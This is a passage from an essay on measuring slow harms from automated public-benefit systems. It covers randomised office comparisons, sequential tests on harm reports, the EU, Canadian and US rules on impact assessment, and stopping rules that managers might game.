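Such a comparison needs many offices as well as many claimants, because claimants at the same office share a manager, queues and a local newspaper. Suppose the agency interviews 50 people in each of 20 reviewed offices and 20 comparison offices. If even 2% of the variation in trust is between offices, each group of 1,000 interviews provides only about as much information as 500 independent ones, and the chance of detecting the 4-point gap falls from 58% to about 34%.

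In *Accountability Infrastructure*, Lubin and Gilbert (2023) similarly propose that online platforms measure what they call structural harms in the randomised trials they already run on new features. These harms are much like slow harms, and include damage to users' mental health and to their trust in society. Platforms mostly review individual posts, which can't reveal such harms. Under the proposal, a company could pursue growth as it liked until a trial showed meaningful harm to a population. Lubin and Gilbert also argue that researchers should start observing these effects before they can fully explain them, as reformers did in nineteenth-century public health. The proposal transfers fairly well to a benefits agency, except that few agencies run trials continually.

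A staggered rollout in random order, like that of Mexico's PROGRESA grants, is easier for ministers to accept because everyone eventually gets the system. But comparing the first offices with the last can mislead if it continues after the last offices have joined. Suppose the first offices begin full reviews three years before the last. Just before the last ones join, trust is 69% in the first offices and 80% in the last, a gap of nearly 11 points. Ten years later, the figures are 50% and 54%. The smaller gap of 4 points looks like recovery, but trust has fallen sharply in both groups.

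Leaving people out of a programme raises an ethical problem, and its seriousness depends on what they miss. Claimants in the comparison offices avoid the burden of a review, but those whom the agency underpays also miss a chance to have the mistake corrected. If the programme is a grant, the comparison group goes without money it may badly need. A lottery is easiest to defend when the agency can't serve everyone at once, or when nobody knows whether the programme helps. Unlike patients in a medical trial, claimants can't decline to take part. If early results show clear harm, the agency ought to stop, even though it may then never learn the size of the late effects. The agency should at least tell claimants about the comparison, since they bear part of its burden for the benefit of later claimants.

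Distrust also spreads to the comparison offices, because claimants there have friends and relatives elsewhere and read the news. If trust drops by 4 points in the reviewed offices and by 2 points in the others as a result, the comparison shows an effect of only 2 points. With 1,000 claimants in each group, the agency would detect a difference that small less than a fifth of the time. The agency can reduce the problem by assigning whole regions, rather than neighbouring offices, to the reviewed and comparison groups. It can also review a large share of claimants in some regions and a small share in others, then check whether unreviewed claimants trust it less where reviews are common. Neither method helps once a story makes the national news, because no group remains unaffected.

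### Checking reports as they arrive

Few officials will wait five years before looking at the data, but frequent checks produce false alarms. An agency that tests each month's complaints at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. If it keeps retesting all the data collected so far at that level, it is certain to get a false alarm eventually. Sequential tests set a stricter standard of evidence, so an agency can check as often as it likes and still limit the total risk of a false alarm.

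Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, apply these tests to reports of harm that people send in themselves. They want to know whether some group sends far more reports than its share of the population would suggest. The best of their three tests resembles a series of bets. For each group, the agency starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every report:

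new score = old score × (1 + λ(z − βμ))

Here z is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, μ is the group's share of the population, β is how much over-representation the agency will tolerate, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1.

Suppose a group is 10% of claimants and β is 1.5, so the agency tolerates up to 15% of reports coming from that group. With λ at 1, each report from the group multiplies the score by 1.85, and each other report multiplies it by 0.85. If the group's true share of reports is exactly 15%, the score's expected value stays the same after each report. The chance that the score ever reaches 400 is then at most 1 in 400, however long the agency keeps watching. An agency that watches 20 groups and raises an alarm only at 400 therefore keeps its total risk of a false alarm within 5%.

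A group that really sends 40% of the reports would reach 400 after about 40 reports, and one that sends 30% after about 85. At 20%, it would take about 660, even with the best choice of λ. (Dai and colleagues' method adjusts λ as the reports come in.)

Over-representation in reports doesn't prove greater harm, since some groups are more willing to report. If a group is over-represented by a factor of β and reports a given harm at most b times as readily as average, its true relative risk is at least β/b. For example, a group that is over-represented by a factor of 1.75 and reports at most 1.25 times as readily suffers the harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. Estimating b requires evidence other than the reports.

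Dai and colleagues tried the tests on American reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. With β at 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Researchers later confirmed the pattern with more data. Dai and colleagues already knew which side effect to look for, though they note that doctors had begun publishing cases early in 2021.

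Their second trial used real mortgage applications from 2019 but simulated who would have reported a refusal. It was harder because it had 115 groups with smaller differences between them. If every rejected applicant reported, the betting test needed about 520 reports at a β of 1.2 and nearly 10,000 at 1.8. Dai and colleagues advise starting with a low β and raising it. A quicker test did badly in one case, where applicants with weak finances were the most likely to report. The groups it flagged first had, on average, only 1.05 times the usual rate of unjustified refusals.

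This is a good way to find harm that falls on one group, but it would miss a lot of slow harm. If reviews wear down every claimant's trust equally, each group's share of the reports stays the same and no score rises. People also have to notice a harm before they can report it, and few people would file a report because they trust an agency slightly less than they did last year.

The mathematics can still help if the agency applies it to a rolling survey instead of volunteered reports. Suppose the agency interviews a few random claimants every week and tests whether trust is still at least 70%. If trust is really 64%, the agency would need about 360 interviews to raise an alarm at the 5% level. If trust is 68%, the agency would need about 3,200.

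*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) contrasts reporting systems that look for one known harm as early as possible with looser ones that look for any important trend. The looser kind suits side effects that nobody has listed, but it makes a fixed rule for action harder to write. Agencies can also tell the public what they found and changed, or contact the people who first reported the problem. That seems wise, since people who never hear back have little reason to report again.

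### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits or to reduce and reclaim them. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Public authorities already using such a system by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change its design. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to standards bodies missing two deadlines for the technical standards that developers were supposed to follow.

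A public body will have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires the assessment to cover how, how long and how often the body will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the body will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. The body must send the results to a regulator. The European Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments on 16 November 2026 and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

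After launch, the body has to update the assessment only if it considers that something in it has changed. It does not have to review the assessment on a fixed date or measure whether the predicted harms occurred. Developers must run their own monitoring system, but its purpose is to check that the product still complies with the act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out that the amendment also removed the Commission's duty to adopt a binding template for developers' monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance by 2 September 2027.

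Developers will also have to report serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights law. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests using such reports to track each type of harm as it goes from rare to rapidly spreading to endemic, with tighter supervision or audits as it spreads. This could reveal a harm that occurs at many agencies but only once at each. But because this method counts incidents, it would miss a gradual change such as a 4-point fall in trust.

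The act also covers only AI, so it would probably exclude Robodebt's averaging, which followed a fixed rule that people wrote. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers simple rules as well as machine learning. Federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose weighted answers put a system at one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. The levels depend partly on how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed, so Canada's rules come closest to addressing slow harm. However, the assessment is based on the effects of each decision, so a system that causes a million brief, reversible annoyances could still get a low score.

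American federal agencies got comparable rules in April 2025, when the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21. It applied to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies had a year to start testing such systems, assessing their impact, monitoring them for adverse effects and offering people a way to appeal. They had to stop using any system that didn't comply, unless they obtained a waiver. The monitoring duty is broad enough to include a loss of trust but doesn't mention it. The memorandum didn't bind the states, which run unemployment insurance and much of Medicaid.

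None of these rules requires anyone to add up small harms over many people and many years. An agency could use the EU assessment to do this, because the agency already has to state in it how often and for how long it will use the system. It could start by multiplying those figures by a rough estimate of the harm per person.

### How Canada assessed its visa triage

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares one of Canada's assessments with what applicants say. The assessed system sorts temporary visa applications by complexity and automatically finds some of the simplest ones eligible. Only officers can refuse an application. They also check every applicant's admissibility, and they don't see the system's rules or analysis.

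The assessment put the system at Level 2, for moderate and reversible effects, and rated its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of its 65 questions about risk asked for a long answer. The department said it tested for bias and kept audit trails, but much of this material isn't public. In a separate peer review, the reviewers praised the model, a decision tree, as simple and clear, but also recommended trying more complex models. The department kept the decision tree, partly because it was easier to explain. By the usual standards of accountability, the department was fairly careful.

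Das and colleagues then collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. About 5% concerned temporary visas. These applicants rarely mentioned algorithms. They wanted to know why officers had refused them and how long they would have to wait. One wrote that the official estimate of the wait had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. Another was pregnant and, after an earlier refusal, was trying to bring her parents over before the birth. Das and colleagues conclude that the assessment fails to treat waiting as a harm, although applicants plan jobs, weddings and care around it.

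That seems right, and it matters for slow harm because an assessment of individual decisions will overlook waiting. A delay doesn't make a decision less correct, and an eventual approval appears to undo the delay. Das and colleagues also argue that triage speeds up the easy cases and does little for people with complicated ones.

But the posts can't show that triage made anyone wait longer. Triage may well have shortened the average wait, and the long delays may have come from a rise in applications or a shortage of officers. People who post on Reddit are also unlikely to be typical, since those whose visas arrive on time have less to discuss. To settle the question, the department would need to publish waiting times for simple and complex cases before and after the launch.

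Some organisations don't produce the required assessment at all. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Many of the others may have complied, because the law lets employers decide whether their software is covered by it, but outsiders can't tell which ones did. Public bodies in the EU will have similar discretion over whether an assessment is out of date.

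### Stopping rules

Officials who have defended a programme for years can usually find a reason to discount a bad figure. A stopping rule makes this harder by fixing the response before the figures arrive. It specifies the measure, the comparison, the level that triggers action, and the action itself.

Medical trials have long used stopping rules, sometimes for harms that no doctor could notice. The Women's Health Initiative in the United States gave 16,608 women a combined hormone treatment or a placebo and planned to follow them for about eight and a half years. In 2002, after just over five years, an independent board recommended stopping because breast cancer cases had crossed a limit set in advance and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. Women on the treatment had about eight more cases of breast cancer a year per 10,000 than women on the placebo. Stopping rules can also do harm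 when people apply the result too widely. Later analyses suggested that the balance of risks and benefits was better for younger women, some of whom may have given up a useful treatment because of the publicity.

In the benefits-review example, every year of full reviews eventually costs 6 million more than it saves. A rule that ends full reviews when trust falls below 70% can't take effect until the end of year three, when the eventual net loss has reached 18 million. A rule that ends them once trust is 5 points below its level at the comparison offices could take effect a year earlier and limit the loss to 12 million. A good surrogate for lost trust might let the agency act even sooner.

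The agency also has to decide what risk of a false alarm to accept, and it need not use the usual 5%. With two surveys of 1,000, raising that risk from 5% to 20% increases the chance of catching the first year's drop from 58% to 81%. Accepting the higher risk is sensible if an alarm only prompts a closer look, or returns the agency to a review intensity of 0.2 until it has better evidence, but it would be reckless if an alarm closed the programme for good. The rule could also let ministers continue despite an alarm, provided they publicly explain why to Parliament.

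A stopping rule also turns the measure it relies on into a target. Suppose trust among 1,000 claimants is really 69%, and the programme must end if the survey figure is below 70%. A manager could raise the figure to 70.4% by leaving 20 of the angriest claimants off the survey's contact list, perhaps by marking their details as out of date. The manager wouldn't need to lie to the agency's auditors, since contact details do go out of date.

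The obvious precaution is to have an outside body, such as the national statistics office, run the survey, with a sample drawn from payment records that include people who have recently stopped claiming. Auditors can also compare the survey with figures that are harder to influence, such as how promptly claimants report changes. Bevan and Hood suggested making the assessment of English hospitals less predictable, so that managers couldn't prepare for it. A benefits agency could do this by letting the outside body vary its questions and choose which offices to survey without notice, provided that the body publishes both afterwards. Changing the questions makes trends harder to follow, so a few would have to stay the same every year, and managers will learn to influence the answers to those.
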